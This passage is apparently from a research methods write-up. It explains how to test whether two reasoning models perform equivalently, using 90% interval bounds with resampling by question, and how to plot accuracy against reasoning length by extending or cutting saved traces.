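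An interval that includes zero is not enough to show that two conditions perform equally well. Lorup accepts two models as equivalent within 1 point only if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies between −1 and +1. The original and briefer models met this criterion on 8,983 problems, but on 279 competition problems the data could not establish equivalence even within 3 points. Traces that share a question aren't independent, so the interval should come from resampling questions, not individual traces.

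### Drawing the curve

To draw a full curve, researchers would repeat the extensions with, for example, 500, 2,000 and 4,000 extra tokens, and cut the same saved traces at several points before their natural end. They should score the cut traces twice, once counting unfinished answers as wrong and once forcing an answer, and report how many traces were unfinished at each cutoff.

The plot should mark the model's accuracy and average length when nobody intervenes. Points to the left of this mark show how much accuracy the model loses when it has to answer early. To the right, only a rise in accuracy after a neutral string is evidence that the model can benefit from thinking longer than it does by default.
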